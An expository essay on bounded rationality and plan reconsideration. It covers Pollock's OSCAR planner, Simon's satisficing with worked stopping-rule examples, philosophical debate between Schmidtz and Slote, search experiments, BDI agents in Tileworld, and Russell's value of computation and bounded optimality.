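Pollock intended to build such an agent. He had spent years developing OSCAR, a program that draws provisional conclusions and withdraws them when it finds reasons against them. According to Pollock, it could reason in real time with about 100,000 beliefs. Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a project to develop a planner within OSCAR that would use probabilities and values without depending on a fixed body of knowledge. Pollock acknowledges the same grant in both the workshop paper and *Against Optimality*.

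Pollock did complete a simpler planner. The abstract of a technical report he lists describes a planner in OSCAR that reasons defeasibly about plans and constructs them roughly as UCPOP, a well-known program of 1992, does. This showed that a planner could adopt plans provisionally and withdraw them later. But UCPOP looks for plans that achieve given goals, without weighing their expected values, so a planner that works like it could not test Pollock's rule.

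In *Against Optimality*, Pollock writes that he is "not yet ready to implement" the theory. He considered his sketch of the four assumptions highly speculative and still had to solve other problems, including how to allow for actions that an agent may be unable to perform. He also thought that building a program too early would obscure the theoretical questions. He was more optimistic in *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, where he describes his aim as an implementable theory. According to the abstract of a later paper on OSCAR, work was under way on a planner that would reason defeasibly about probabilities and values.

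Neither Pollock nor anyone else seems to have published a program that implements the whole theory. His argument that an agent should judge a new plan together with its existing plans doesn't depend on one, and the truck example is enough to illustrate it. But his claims about feasibility remain largely untested, and they are essential to the theory because he rejects maximising partly on the grounds that real agents cannot do it. Pollock doubted that anyone could get the theory wholly right without implementing it. The nearest evidence comes from other planning programs that start with a workable plan and improve it step by step.

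## Selling a house and buying fuel: when to accept an option and when to keep looking

An agent that keeps improving its plans must eventually act on one of them, and it cannot undo every action. The robot truck in one of Pollock's examples can change its plan on the way to buy fuel if it finds a cheaper station, but the seller in Simon's main example can't sell the house again when a better offer arrives. Each man's rule suits his own example better than it suits the other's.

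### Simon's house seller

In Simon's example, the seller must accept or reject each day's offers before she sees the next day's. Every day she sets an acceptance price. If any offer exceeds it, she takes the highest one. Otherwise she keeps the house and waits for the next day's offers. She might regard 15,000 dollars as acceptable, anything more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory.

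Simon classes both 16,000 and 25,000 dollars as satisfactory, although any seller would prefer 25,000. He argues that the seller may never have to choose between the two prices, because she has an offer of 16,000 today and only a chance of 25,000 later. He adds that dividing prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory may be a fair approximation if extra money matters much less to her once she has enough.

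The seller still has to set her acceptance price. In an appendix, Simon works out the best one for a seller who knows the probability of each offer on every future day. It should equal the price she can expect to get if she doesn't sell today and sets the best acceptance price on each later day. She can calculate it by working backwards from a last day, when she will take whatever she can get.

Suppose she receives one offer a day for four days, and each is equally likely to be any amount between 10,000 and 20,000 dollars. On day 4 she must accept whatever she is offered, which is 15,000 on average, so her acceptance price on day 3, the lowest offer she should take, is 15,000. She has an even chance of getting more than that on day 3, and such offers average 17,500. Otherwise she waits for day 4 and can expect 15,000. Her average sale price if she reaches day 3 is therefore 16,250, which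 is her acceptance price for day 2. The same calculation gives an acceptance price of 16,953 for day 1 and an average sale price of 17,417 over the four days.

The seller's acceptance price falls as the deadline approaches, even if the offers are no worse than she expected. In Simon's account of satisficing, the aspiration level falls instead because the agent has had trouble finding satisfactory options. A seller who knows the probabilities of different offers should treat a run of low ones as bad luck, because it doesn't affect the next offer. But if she doesn't know the probabilities, low offers are evidence of a weak market, and she has good reason to lower her price.

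Simon thought that real sellers are in this second position. A seller needs almost complete information about future offers to calculate the best acceptance price, but she can apply a price without any. He describes a seller with a more "bumbling" kind of rationality, who starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in until she accepts one, without calculating any probabilities.

In the four-day example, the seller loses little by setting her minimum price imprecisely. If she insists on at least 15,000 dollars for three days and then takes whatever she is offered on the fourth, she gets 17,188 on average, which is 229 less than with the best plan. With a minimum of 16,000, she gets 65 less than with the best plan, and if she takes the first offer, she gets 2,417 less.

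### When every offer has a cost

Now suppose the seller has no deadline but must pay c to attract each offer, perhaps in advertising. Each offer is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1.

Suppose she can already get r. The next offer has a probability of 1 − r of being better, and if it is better, it exceeds r by (1 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more offer is therefore (1 − r)²/2. She should pay for it if this is more than c, and stop if it is less. The two are equal when

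r = 1 − √(2c)

This is her reservation value, the level at which accepting an offer is exactly as good as looking further. The formula applies when c is at most 0.5, because above that even the first offer costs more than it is worth on average. She needs to consider only one further offer at a time, because the probabilities and the cost never change, so if another offer isn't worth paying for now, it won't become worthwhile after she has paid for one.

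If c is 0.02, her reservation value is 1 − √0.04 = 0.8. Each offer has a 0.2 chance of reaching this level, so she needs five offers on average, which cost her 0.1 in total. The offer she accepts is worth 0.9 on average, leaving a net result of 0.8. This equals her reservation value because a seller about to start looking is in the same position as one who has just rejected an offer.

Other thresholds give these results at the same cost per offer:

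| Threshold | Average number of offers | Average value accepted | Average search cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first offer) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

A satisficer who sets her threshold at 0.6 or 0.9 without any calculation still gets most of the available value. If she sets it at 0.99 and never lowers it, she does much worse than she would by taking the first offer.

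Calculating the reservation value can also be disastrous if the probabilities are wrong. If the seller believes that offers range up to 1 but none exceeds 0.7, and she holds out for 0.8, she will keep paying for offers for ever. A bumbling seller, who starts at 0.8 and lowers her threshold by 0.05 after every rejection, is protected against this mistake and gives up only a little if offers do range up to 1. In that market she gets about 0.77 on average, when the best possible average is 0.8. In the weaker market she gets about 0.44, when the best possible is 0.53.

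### Provisional plans and final decisions

Unlike the house seller, Pollock's truck can adopt a plan to refuel at one station and replace the plan later. Suppose it finds three stations, one after another, where refuelling would be worth 0.3, 0.6 and 0.85, and that each search reduces the value by 0.02. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the truck could not replace a plan it had adopted.

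| Station's value | Threshold of 0.8 | Threshold of 0.5 | Pollock's rule, replaceable plans | Pollock's rule, final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Reject | Reject | Adopt | Adopt and stop |
| 0.6 | Reject | Accept and stop | Replace the 0.3 plan | – |
| 0.85 | Accept and stop | – | Replace the 0.6 plan | – |
| Net result | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

While a plan can still be replaced, adopting a poor one does no harm. The truck ends up at the same station as a satisficer with the best threshold, without needing a threshold, and does better than a satisficer whose threshold is too low. Pollock had this advantage in mind when he objected that a satisficer would stay content with its original plan after finding a better one.

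However, the truck must also decide when to stop looking and fill its tank, and Pollock doesn't specify a stopping point. One solution is to treat looking for another station as a plan and apply his test of whether it adds value to the master plan. When the best station so far is worth 0.3, another look has an expected gain of 0.7²/2 = 0.245, less 0.02 for the search, so it adds 0.225. At 0.6 it adds 0.06, and at 0.85 it loses about 0.009. The truck should therefore look twice more after finding the first station and then refuel. The reservation value of 0.8 leads to the same decisions, so an agent that knows the probabilities can reach the best stopping rule through Pollock's test.

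The house seller can go wrong if she applies the same test to offers. If she compares selling for 0.3 with never selling, she will accept. Pollock makes every adoption defeasible, but that doesn't help her because the sale is final. If she takes the first positive offer, she gets 0.48 on average after paying to get the offer, when she could have averaged 0.8.

A defender of Pollock could reply that the seller's master plan should already include continuing to look. With a threshold of 0.8, that plan is worth 0.8, so replacing it with a sale at 0.3 would lose 0.5, and the rule forbids the sale. This is a good reply, but it works only if the seller has already thought of the plan to keep looking and estimated its value. An agent that starts with no plans may receive an offer before it has done either.

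Adopting a plan and acting on it therefore need different tests. An agent can safely adopt any plan that improves on what it has if it loses nothing by adopting it and can still change its mind. Before taking a step it cannot reverse, it should also compare that step with waiting.

Many decisions can be reversed, but at a loss. Suppose the truck has to reserve a place at any station it chooses and pays a fee of 0.05 whenever it cancels. Switching from the station worth 0.3 to the one worth 0.6 gains 0.25 after the fee, and switching again to the one worth 0.85 gains another 0.2. Both changes pass Pollock's test, but the two fees reduce the truck's net result from 0.79 to 0.69, so it would have done better to wait before reserving.

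Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, discusses a similar problem for people who move house. Someone who moves every month keeps paying to move and never stays long enough to enjoy the better house. In an invented example, a move costs 12 and each new house is better than the last by 1 a month. Someone who expects to stay for two years will calculate that moving gains 24 − 12 = 12. If they leave after six months for a still better house, they will have lost 6 on the first move. They could make the same mistake every time, because each calculation leaves out the next move. Schmidtz concludes that people need periods in which they are content with what they have and stop searching. He extends the point to jobs and marriages, some of whose rewards come only to people who have stopped looking for something better.

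This is a problem for a planner that never stops looking for improvements. Pollock could answer that the expected value of a move should include the possibility of moving again, and that a firm plan to stay may have positive value. But an agent that reconsiders moving whenever a new house appears doesn't have a firm plan to stay.

However, a provisional plan protects the agent if its search is cut short. Suppose that after the truck finds the station worth 0.3, there is a 0.1 chance that a fault stops its search. If the fault occurs, a truck that has kept a plan to refuel there still gets 0.3, while a satisficer that has dismissed the station as unsatisfactory gets nothing. The provisional plan is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 as insurance. A satisficer could avoid this loss by remembering the station and returning to it, but it would then be keeping a provisional plan too.

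### Whether a threshold is maximising with search costs counted

A seller who follows the best stopping rule sets a minimum price and takes the first offer that reaches it, as a satisficer does. This suggests that satisficing is just maximising by an agent that accounts for the resources it spends on search. Simon observed that a psychologist would use the aspiration level as the boundary, while an economist would use the price at which the seller is indifferent between selling and not selling.

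Schmidtz rejects the reduction of satisficing to maximising because he regards them as different rules for ending a search. A satisficer stops when an option is good enough, while a maximiser who counts search costs stops when the expected benefit of looking further is less than its cost. They may stop at the same point, but they use different information to decide. In a cafeteria, for example, a satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough, while a maximiser continues to the end of the counter or until more looking isn't worth the time. The satisficer may miss a better meal, and even the best meal available may not be satisfactory.

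Schmidtz writes the maximiser's test as the probability of finding a better option, times the utility of finding one, minus the cost of further search. The utility must be the improvement over the option in hand. If the seller has an offer of 0.85 and offers go up to 1, the next offer has a 0.15 chance of being better, by 0.075 on average. The expected gain is about 0.011, less than the search cost of 0.02, so she should stop. Using the full value of the better offer, 0.925 on average, would give about 0.139 and wrongly lead her to continue.

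The information this test requires may take more effort to collect than it is worth. To find the best moment to stop comparing brands of toothpaste, a shopper would need to know the chance of finding a better brand, and Schmidtz thinks this is rarely worth finding out. The shopper could settle for a rough idea of when to stop, but he argues that the shopper is then satisficing about when to stop instead of about toothpaste.

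Even so, Schmidtz doesn't think satisficing is justified in itself. People have many goals, and time spent on one is not available for the others. Settling for a satisfactory house can make someone's life as a whole go better, even if a longer search would have found a better house. Schmidtz calls the best result for one part of life a local optimum and the best result for life as a whole a global optimum. He argues that people should often satisfice locally for the sake of the global optimum.

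Schmidtz also suggests that a threshold is the better method for people who know exactly what they want and for choices with low stakes. One acquaintance listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first that had 85 per cent of them. The first house he saw scored 85 per cent, and he bought it. People who know more about the available houses than about their own wishes may do better to set a time limit and then take the house they like best. Schmidtz allows people to change methods as they learn. Someone who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes might conclude that they had been too pessimistic, and raise the threshold.

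Schmidtz is right that the two rules are different procedures, since a satisficer can apply a threshold without knowing any probabilities. But the maximiser's calculation explains why some thresholds are better than others. When each offer costs 0.02, a threshold of 0.8 is better than one of 0.6, and both are far better than 0.99, whether or not the person using them knows why. We can therefore accept satisficing as a method and still use expected value to judge how well it works.

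A global optimum is harder to use as the standard, because there may not be one. Schmidtz accepts this and discusses Pollock's example of a wine that keeps improving. He thinks the owner can reasonably decide to drink it by the end of the year and then pick New Year's Eve. No particular day is best, but picking some day is better than never deciding. That justifies picking a day, but it doesn't justify picking New Year's Eve this year over New Year's Eve next year, when the wine would be better.

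### Turning down a better option

Slote defends satisficing even when it serves no larger goal. Schmidtz reports Slote's example of a house seller who accepts the first good offer even though waiting a few days for a higher one would involve no cost or risk. The seller isn't anxious or in a hurry but wants no more than a good price, and Slote considers the choice rational.

Schmidtz suspects that the example seems reasonable because real sellers face risks. In a real housing market, someone who turns down a satisfactory offer may never get another. Accepting is therefore common sense, but we can't assume that it would still be common sense if there were no risk.

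The reservation value supports his suspicion. As the cost of another offer falls to zero, the reservation value rises to 1, so a seller with unlimited time and no costs should reject every offer below the maximum. In the uniform example, an offer of exactly 1 has a probability of zero, so she would never sell, much like the immortal owner of the wine. Common sense is unreliable in such an unusual situation. If she instead has an offer of 0.7 and can keep it open while she waits for only one more, waiting has an expected gain of 0.3²/2 = 0.045 and no possible loss, so a seller who knows this and cares only about the price has no reason to refuse to wait.

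The argument against Slote is even stronger when the seller already has both offers. Suppose she has offers of $200,000 and $210,000, considers both satisfactory and prefers the larger. According to Schmidtz, she can't justify taking the smaller one by pointing out that it is satisfactory, because the larger one is too. Whatever makes the larger offer better is a reason to take it. Schmidtz notes that the philosopher Philip Pettit made the same point in a 1984 reply to Slote.

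Slote answers that people don't always need a reason for choosing one thing over another. A woman who takes a blouse from her wardrobe isn't irrational just because she can't explain why she chose it over similar ones. Schmidtz agrees that she isn't irrational, but disagrees about what follows from the example. If she is late for a train, it may be rational to choose on impulse, because deliberating would take too long. That doesn't make it rational to examine two blouses, judge one clearly better, and deliberately wear the other.

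Slote could also appeal to a preference for moderation. Schmidtz accepts that someone might want a modest life for its own sake, or because wealth would distract them. But then the smaller offer is better by that person's own standards, so taking it isn't choosing the worse option. Slote is left claiming that someone may choose what they themselves consider worse, for no further reason. Schmidtz and Pettit have the stronger argument, but it doesn't count against Simon's rule, because his seller never takes the lower of two offers he holds.

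The two offers pose some difficulty for Pollock's rule. It permits any change with positive marginal expected value, so it permits selling for 200,000 dollars, which is better than not selling. Elsewhere in *Against Optimality*, he says that the better of two plans is the one that adds more to the master plan, so an agent that had provisionally adopted the lower offer would find that switching was an improvement. But his formal rule does not require the agent to compare the offers before signing the contract.

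### Choosing the best of the options in view

Some decision theorists have replied to Pollock that a limited agent should choose the best of its salient options, the ones that stand out to it at the time. They argue that this has the virtues of his rule without some of its drawbacks. The proposal resembles Pollock's own 1995 rule.

It does share the main virtues. The agent doesn't have to construct a universal plan or examine options it hasn't thought of. The list is finite, so the problem of having no best option doesn't arise, at least for the moment. The two offers for the house are also easy to handle, since both are salient and the seller must take the higher.

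The proposal also prevents the seller from accepting 0.3, but only if continuing to look is one of her salient options. If she thinks only of selling now or keeping the house for ever, she will sell. Likewise, the agent that got stuck with a plan to carry the gold and silver together will escape only if it thinks of making two separate trips. The proposal therefore doesn't remove the agent's tendency to get stuck, because that depends on which options it thinks of rather than on how it compares them.

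An agent can also satisfy the rule of choosing its best salient option by having very few ideas. If the only plan it has thought of is bad but slightly better than doing nothing, it satisfies the rule by adopting that plan. The rule therefore needs a standard for how long to search for options, and a reservation value can provide one only when the agent knows roughly what it might find. Thinking about options also takes time and computing power, which raises further problems beyond those of going to look for them.

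New options also become salient over time. A truck that chooses the best station it knows of and then discovers a better one will switch, as Pollock recommends. An immortal wine owner who considers only the next hundred days will choose the last of them, and when that day arrives she will consider another hundred. Over a long period, the two rules behave much the same. Choosing the best salient option is better at the moment of acting, especially when the action is final, because the agent must then compare all the options it has in view. An agent can combine the rules by adopting improvements provisionally as it finds them and comparing all its known options, including waiting, before an irreversible step.

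### How people search

In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Caplin, Dean and Martin tested whether people search as Simon described. They asked New York University students to choose among amounts of money, each written in words as a sum to work out. Each list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each sum had three or seven additions and subtractions. The options were worth about 4 dollars on average, and the students received the value of their choices in two rounds picked at random. Everyone would prefer more money, so the experimenters could tell when someone had missed the best option.

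With no time limit, 22 students made 657 choices and missed the best option in almost 38 per cent of them. On average they gave up 3.12 dollars a round, or 17 per cent of the highest amount available. The share of rounds in which they missed the best option rose from 7 per cent with ten simple sums to 65 per cent with forty complicated ones.

In another experiment, 76 students had two minutes in which they could change their selection as often as they liked. Their payment depended on what they had selected at a random moment, and they learned the moment only afterwards. This gave them a reason to select a good option as soon as they found one and replace it when they found a better one, much as Pollock's truck does with its fuel plans.

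Caplin and colleagues classified 68 of the 76 students as searching one option at a time, because nearly all their changes were to higher amounts. They then estimated the amount at which these students stopped looking. The failure rates below cover the rounds that students finished before the time limit.

| Number of options | Operations in each sum | Missed the best option | Estimated stopping level |
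|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | $9.54 |
| 20 | 3 | 26% | $11.18 |
| 40 | 3 | 38% | $15.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 47% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 7 | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 7 | 81% | $10.84 |

The rule of stopping once an amount reached a fixed level correctly described about 86 per cent of the students' decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and 78 per cent when they were complicated, compared with 50 per cent if they had stopped at random. A fixed time limit did not fit their behaviour, because students who found a large amount early stopped quickly, while those who kept finding small amounts searched for longer.

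Caplin and colleagues also considered whether the students had looked at every option but made arithmetic mistakes. The mistakes would have had to be very large to explain the choices, and even then the model predicted that students would miss the best of forty complicated options 44 per cent of the time, but they missed it 81 per cent of the time. Mistakes of that size would also have made students switch to lower amounts more often than they did.

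The results support Simon's description of how people search, but only partly fit the best stopping rule. The students accepted less when the sums were harder, as the rule recommends if harder sums take more effort to evaluate. But they held out for more when the list was longer, although the best stopping level does not depend on the number of options. A student who cared only about average winnings would stop at 9.54 dollars if the effort of evaluating another simple sum was worth about 36 cents to them, and at 15.54 dollars if it was worth about 8 cents. The sums were equally difficult in both cases, so no single value for that effort can explain both levels.

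Because the payment time was random, a better option was less likely to affect the students' payment the longer they searched. They should therefore have gradually lowered their standards, but Caplin and colleagues found little evidence that they did. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have used a rule of thumb that works reasonably well in many situations, as Simon proposed, rather than calculating the best rule for each task. In everyday life, for example, a longer list may be worth exploring because it teaches people what is available. The students might have kept this habit even though the experimenters had already shown them how the amounts were distributed.

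About half the students in the second experiment searched the screen from top to bottom, and they were more likely to miss the best option when it was near the bottom. A stopping level predicts when people will accept an option, but which option they end up with also depends on the order in which they search.

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked the eye movements of people choosing among different numbers of options under time pressure. People were good at picking the best of the items they had seen, which is close to choosing the best salient option. Their rule for when to stop looking combined features of the optimal stopping rule and satisficing. People also looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices towards the items there.

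## The Tileworld experiments: how often an agent should reconsider its plans

When an agent stops to look for a better plan, the world may change before it finds one. A delivery it was planning may no longer be needed, or an opportunity may have passed. An agent that keeps looking for improvements, as Pollock advises, can therefore do worse than one that carries out the plan it has.

Around 1990, AI researchers began to measure this trade-off in a simulated world called Tileworld. Their experiments grew out of a theory of planning in which an agent's existing plans have a different role than they do in Pollock's theory.

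### Plans that limit what an agent thinks about

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman and colleagues argue that plans guide an agent's actions and also reduce how much it has to think. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting this afternoon no longer has to work out how best to spend the afternoon, only how to get there, and she can ignore options that would make her miss it. Her plans must be fairly stable, because if she reconsidered them whenever something changed, they would not save her any thinking.

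They propose a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, which keeps separate records of what the agent believes, wants and has decided to do. One part of the program generates ways to complete the agent's unfinished plans, and another generates new options when the agent's surroundings change.

Each proposal goes through a compatibility filter, which checks whether the agent could carry it out along with its existing plans. If so, the agent considers it alongside any competing proposals. The filter normally discards incompatible proposals, but an override lets through those that meet certain conditions, such as offering a large saving. The agent then weighs each of these against the plan it conflicts with, and may still keep the plan.

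The filter must take much less computing than deliberation does. It might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, although a filter this simple will let through some incompatible options and block some compatible ones. Leaving some details of a plan undecided reduces conflicts. A plan to spend all one's cash on lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not with a plan to buy the book that leaves the method of payment open.

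Bratman and colleagues illustrate the design with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie plans to fix a faulty screen with a new picture tube she has brought. They call her cautious if she reconsiders this plan when an incompatible option turns up, and bold if she does not.

| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast control is off | Reconsiders and turns it on | Yes, this is much cheaper than a new tube |
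| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, repair is slightly better, but deciding took too long |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | No, the deliberation changed nothing |
| A spare tube, worse than the one she brought | Carries on | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | Carries on | No |
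| A spare tube, slightly better, but comparing would delay important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie uses the worse of two available tubes. Bratman and colleagues do not fault her for this, because finding out which was better would have taken more effort than the difference between them justified.

No override can get every case right. If an agent deliberated only when this would lead to a worthwhile change, it could skip the deliberation and adopt the new option immediately. With a more sensitive override, the agent misses fewer opportunities but wastes more thought, so designers can only choose a setting that suits its usual work. If tubes are expensive, for example, Rosie should reconsider when she might avoid using one, even though she'll sometimes find that she needs it.

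### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) described a simulated world for testing such settings. An agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and carrying tiles to holes, while objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter chooses. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way of controlling an agent's reasoning to depend largely on its environment.

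Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finished each plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsidered at every opportunity. They found that committing to existing plans could be effective. Martha Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated and extended their experiments in a more complicated world. Agents in the original had little to think about, because they earned the same score however they filled a hole. In the new version, they earned more if the tiles matched the hole's shape. They could also carry several tiles at once, but this used more fuel, and they had to refuel.

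Martha Pollack compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change. She ran each combination 51 times for 80,000 units of time, one unit being the time an agent took to move one unit of distance. The least committed agent interrupted its work to consider every change it perceived, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan.

On average, the most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every rate of change, although the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. Its advantage grew as the world sped up, then shrank. In a slow world, few new options appear and an agent usually has time to consider them. In a faster world, more options appear and an agent loses more by spending time thinking about them, so it gains more by ignoring some. But when the world changes so fast that an agent can complete only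 a few tasks, it also loses more by missing a good opportunity. In the fastest world, both agents scored very poorly.

In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Schut and Wooldridge compared three kinds of agent. The bold agent planned a route and followed it to the end, the cautious agent planned again before every step, and the adaptive agent decided at each step whether to reconsider. The grid was 20 squares by 20, and an agent scored 10 points for each hole it reached. Forming a plan took zero, one, two or four time steps. Schut and Wooldridge measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the score it could in principle have achieved.

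Holes lasted for 240 to 960 ticks of the world's clock, and the rate of change was the number of ticks that passed each time the agent took a step. At a rate of 28, a hole lasted between about 9 and 34 steps, so it could easily vanish while the agent was crossing the grid.

When planning took no time, the bold agent did better at rates of change below about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that. Schut and Wooldridge say this fits the intuition that an agent should keep to its plan in a stable world and drop it quickly in a changeable one. That intuition explains the results in fast worlds better than those in slow ones, because when planning takes no time and little has changed, a cautious agent should usually choose the same hole again and lose nothing. The bold agent's lead in slow worlds may therefore come from a detail of the simulation.

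When planning took four steps, the cautious agent suffered most. If a hole is ten steps away, the bold agent needs 4 + 10 = 14 steps to reach it, and the cautious one needs 10 × (4 + 1) = 50. At a rate of 28, about 79 per cent of holes last at least 14 steps, but none lasts 50.

To decide whether to reconsider its plan, the adaptive agent divided the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes it expected to have appeared since it last deliberated. If its current hole was closer than the result, it carried on, and otherwise it reconsidered. For example, if the average distance was 10 steps and the agent expected two new holes to have appeared, it reconsidered unless its current hole was less than five steps away.

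The test is crude: with four new holes, it uses a distance of 2.5, but for an agent in the middle of a large open grid, the nearest of four randomly placed holes is about six steps away on average. Even so, when planning took no time, the adaptive agent outperformed both other agents at every rate of change. When planning took four steps, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves.

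The adaptive agent also reconsidered more often when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning. But longer planning also makes each reconsideration take more time, and the test doesn't account for that time. This may be why the adaptive agent lost its lead in effectiveness when planning was slow.

These results show that no fixed level of commitment is best in every world. How much an agent gains by choosing its own level is harder to judge, because Schut and Wooldridge gave the adaptive agent accurate information about how often holes appeared, and this rate stayed the same throughout a run. They called these assumptions demanding and planned to have later agents learn the rate themselves.

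Commitment is also less useful when an agent can do more computation. Simari and Parsons treated Tileworld as a Markov decision problem. In small worlds, even approximations to the best policy outperformed the BDI approach.

### The value of a computation

The adaptive agent's test is a simplified version of a method developed by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated thinking as another action whose expected value an agent can estimate. The agent always has a default action, which is the best one it has found so far. According to Schut and Wooldridge's account, the value of a further computation d is

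V(d) = E[U(A′) − U(A)] − C(d)

Here A is the default action, A′ is the action the agent will choose after the computation, and E is the expected difference between their utilities. C(d) is the utility lost to the delay. The agent performs the computation with the highest value if that value is positive, and otherwise carries out the default action.

Suppose a delivery robot is about to take the main road, which is worth 10. A back road has a 0.3 chance of being worth 16 and a 0.7 chance of being worth 6, so its expected value is 9. The robot can find out which by analysing its map. If the back road is worth 16, the robot will take it and gain 6; otherwise it will keep to the main road. The expected gain from the analysis is therefore 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, before counting the delay. Suppose each minute of delay reduces the value of either route by 1. If the analysis takes one minute, the net expected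 gain is 0.8, so the robot should do it. If it takes two minutes, the net expected gain is −0.2, so the robot should set off at once.

The computation is valuable because it might change what the robot does. If the robot already knew that the back road was worth between 8 and 9.9, calculating the exact figure would gain nothing. A long calculation that could only make the robot more confident in the main road would also waste time.

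An agent may have many possible computations to choose from, and one may be useful only if another follows it. Russell and Wefald therefore simplified the problem by assuming that the agent considers one computation at a time and estimates the value of each as if the agent would act immediately afterwards.

These assumptions can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose the back road is worth 20 if its bridge is open and its tunnel is clear, and nothing otherwise. Each has an independent 0.5 chance of being usable, and the robot loses 0.5 for each one it checks. If it checks the bridge and finds it open, the back road's expected value rises to 10, which is no better than the main road. Checking the bridge alone therefore gains nothing and loses 0.5, and the same is true of the tunnel. But if the robot plans to check the tunnel whenever it finds the bridge open, it has a 0.25 chance of gaining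 10. The expected gain is 2.5 and the expected loss from checking is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the two checks together are worth 1.75, but a robot that considers them one at a time will make neither.

### Deciding how long to think

Calculating the value of a computation also takes time. If the robot spends a minute working out that analysing the map is worth 0.8, it has lost 1 to discover a gain of 0.8. It could first have checked whether this calculation was worthwhile, but the check would have taken time too. An agent that had to justify every calculation in this way could never begin, because each check would need another before it.

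One reply is to stop after a fixed number of levels. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, study how much of an agent's limited resources should go to reasoning about its own reasoning. They treat the resources needed to work out this division as constant, so no further level of calculation is necessary.

This is reasonable if the last level takes little computation. Suppose the robot can roughly estimate the value of analysing the map using computing time worth 0.01. Considering first whether to make the estimate could save at most 0.01, so the robot should just make it. But the estimate may be poor, and having to stop somewhere doesn't show that an agent has stopped at the right level.

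Another reply is to settle in advance when the agent will reconsider. Designers do this for a robot by giving it a filter override, and people do it by forming habits. Bratman emphasises cases in which someone keeps to an intention out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider it. Without that deliberation, the regress never begins.

A policy can be worth a lot of work because the agent will use it many times. Suppose that designing one takes 1,000 units of work and that it saves 0.5 units on each of 10,000 decisions. It saves 4,000 units overall, although 1,000 units would have been far too much work for any one of those decisions. But if the agent's circumstances change, the policy may no longer suit them. Van Zee and Icard have tested several strategies for controlling when an agent reconsiders its plans in Tileworld, where an experimenter can make such changes deliberately.

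The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected to moral theories that rely on rules. If a rule is valuable only because following it usually has good results, it seems irrational to follow it when breaking it would clearly be better. Smart called this "rule-worship", and his objection applies to habits too. Bratman judges habits of reconsideration by their consequences, but in response to this objection he does so only when the agent keeps to an intention without deliberating. A person who has already compared two plans and knows that the new one is better can't save the effort of comparing them by sticking to the old one.

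Philosophers still debate when an agent should reconsider its plans. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani describes the task as finding principles for when an agent ought to undo an earlier commitment.

### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), reply to the regress by asking whether an agent's program is the best one its hardware could run, rather than whether the agent chose the best action or thought for the best length of time.

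They distinguish this standard from perfect rationality, which means always maximising expected value, and from two others. Under one of these, calculative rationality, an agent eventually works out what would have been the best action when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind would find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, give a medical example. The diagnostic program MYCIN could not allow for time pressure. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to identify an infection, MYCIN could not decide any sooner, although doctors often have to.

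An agent with metalevel rationality would choose the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a standard like this in 1971. Russell and Subramanian object that choosing how to think also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

Their own standard is bounded optimality. Let M be a machine, l a program that it can run, and p(E) the probability that the agent will face environment E. The value of the program is

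V(l, M) = Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

where V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs l in E, including the consequences of any delay. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher value. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can store 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. Only some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament rules.

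Bounded optimality avoids the regress because it doesn't require a program's deliberation to be justified by further deliberation. The program may calculate the value of some computations, follow a fixed rule, or not deliberate at all. A program that spends too long choosing how to deliberate will have a lower value than one that spends less time on it.

Russell and Subramanian prove that they can find the best program for some simple machines. One of their examples is a mail sorter that must choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. It has several procedures for choosing, each with a known running time and average quality, and uses the best answer it has when time runs out. In a numerical illustration, procedure 1 takes two seconds and has a quality of 0.2, procedure 2 takes five seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and procedure 3 takes seven seconds and has a quality of 0.7.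 Their formulas give these values:

| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline at 10 seconds | Deadline equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure 1 only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Procedure 2 only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Procedure 3 only | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| All three in order | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

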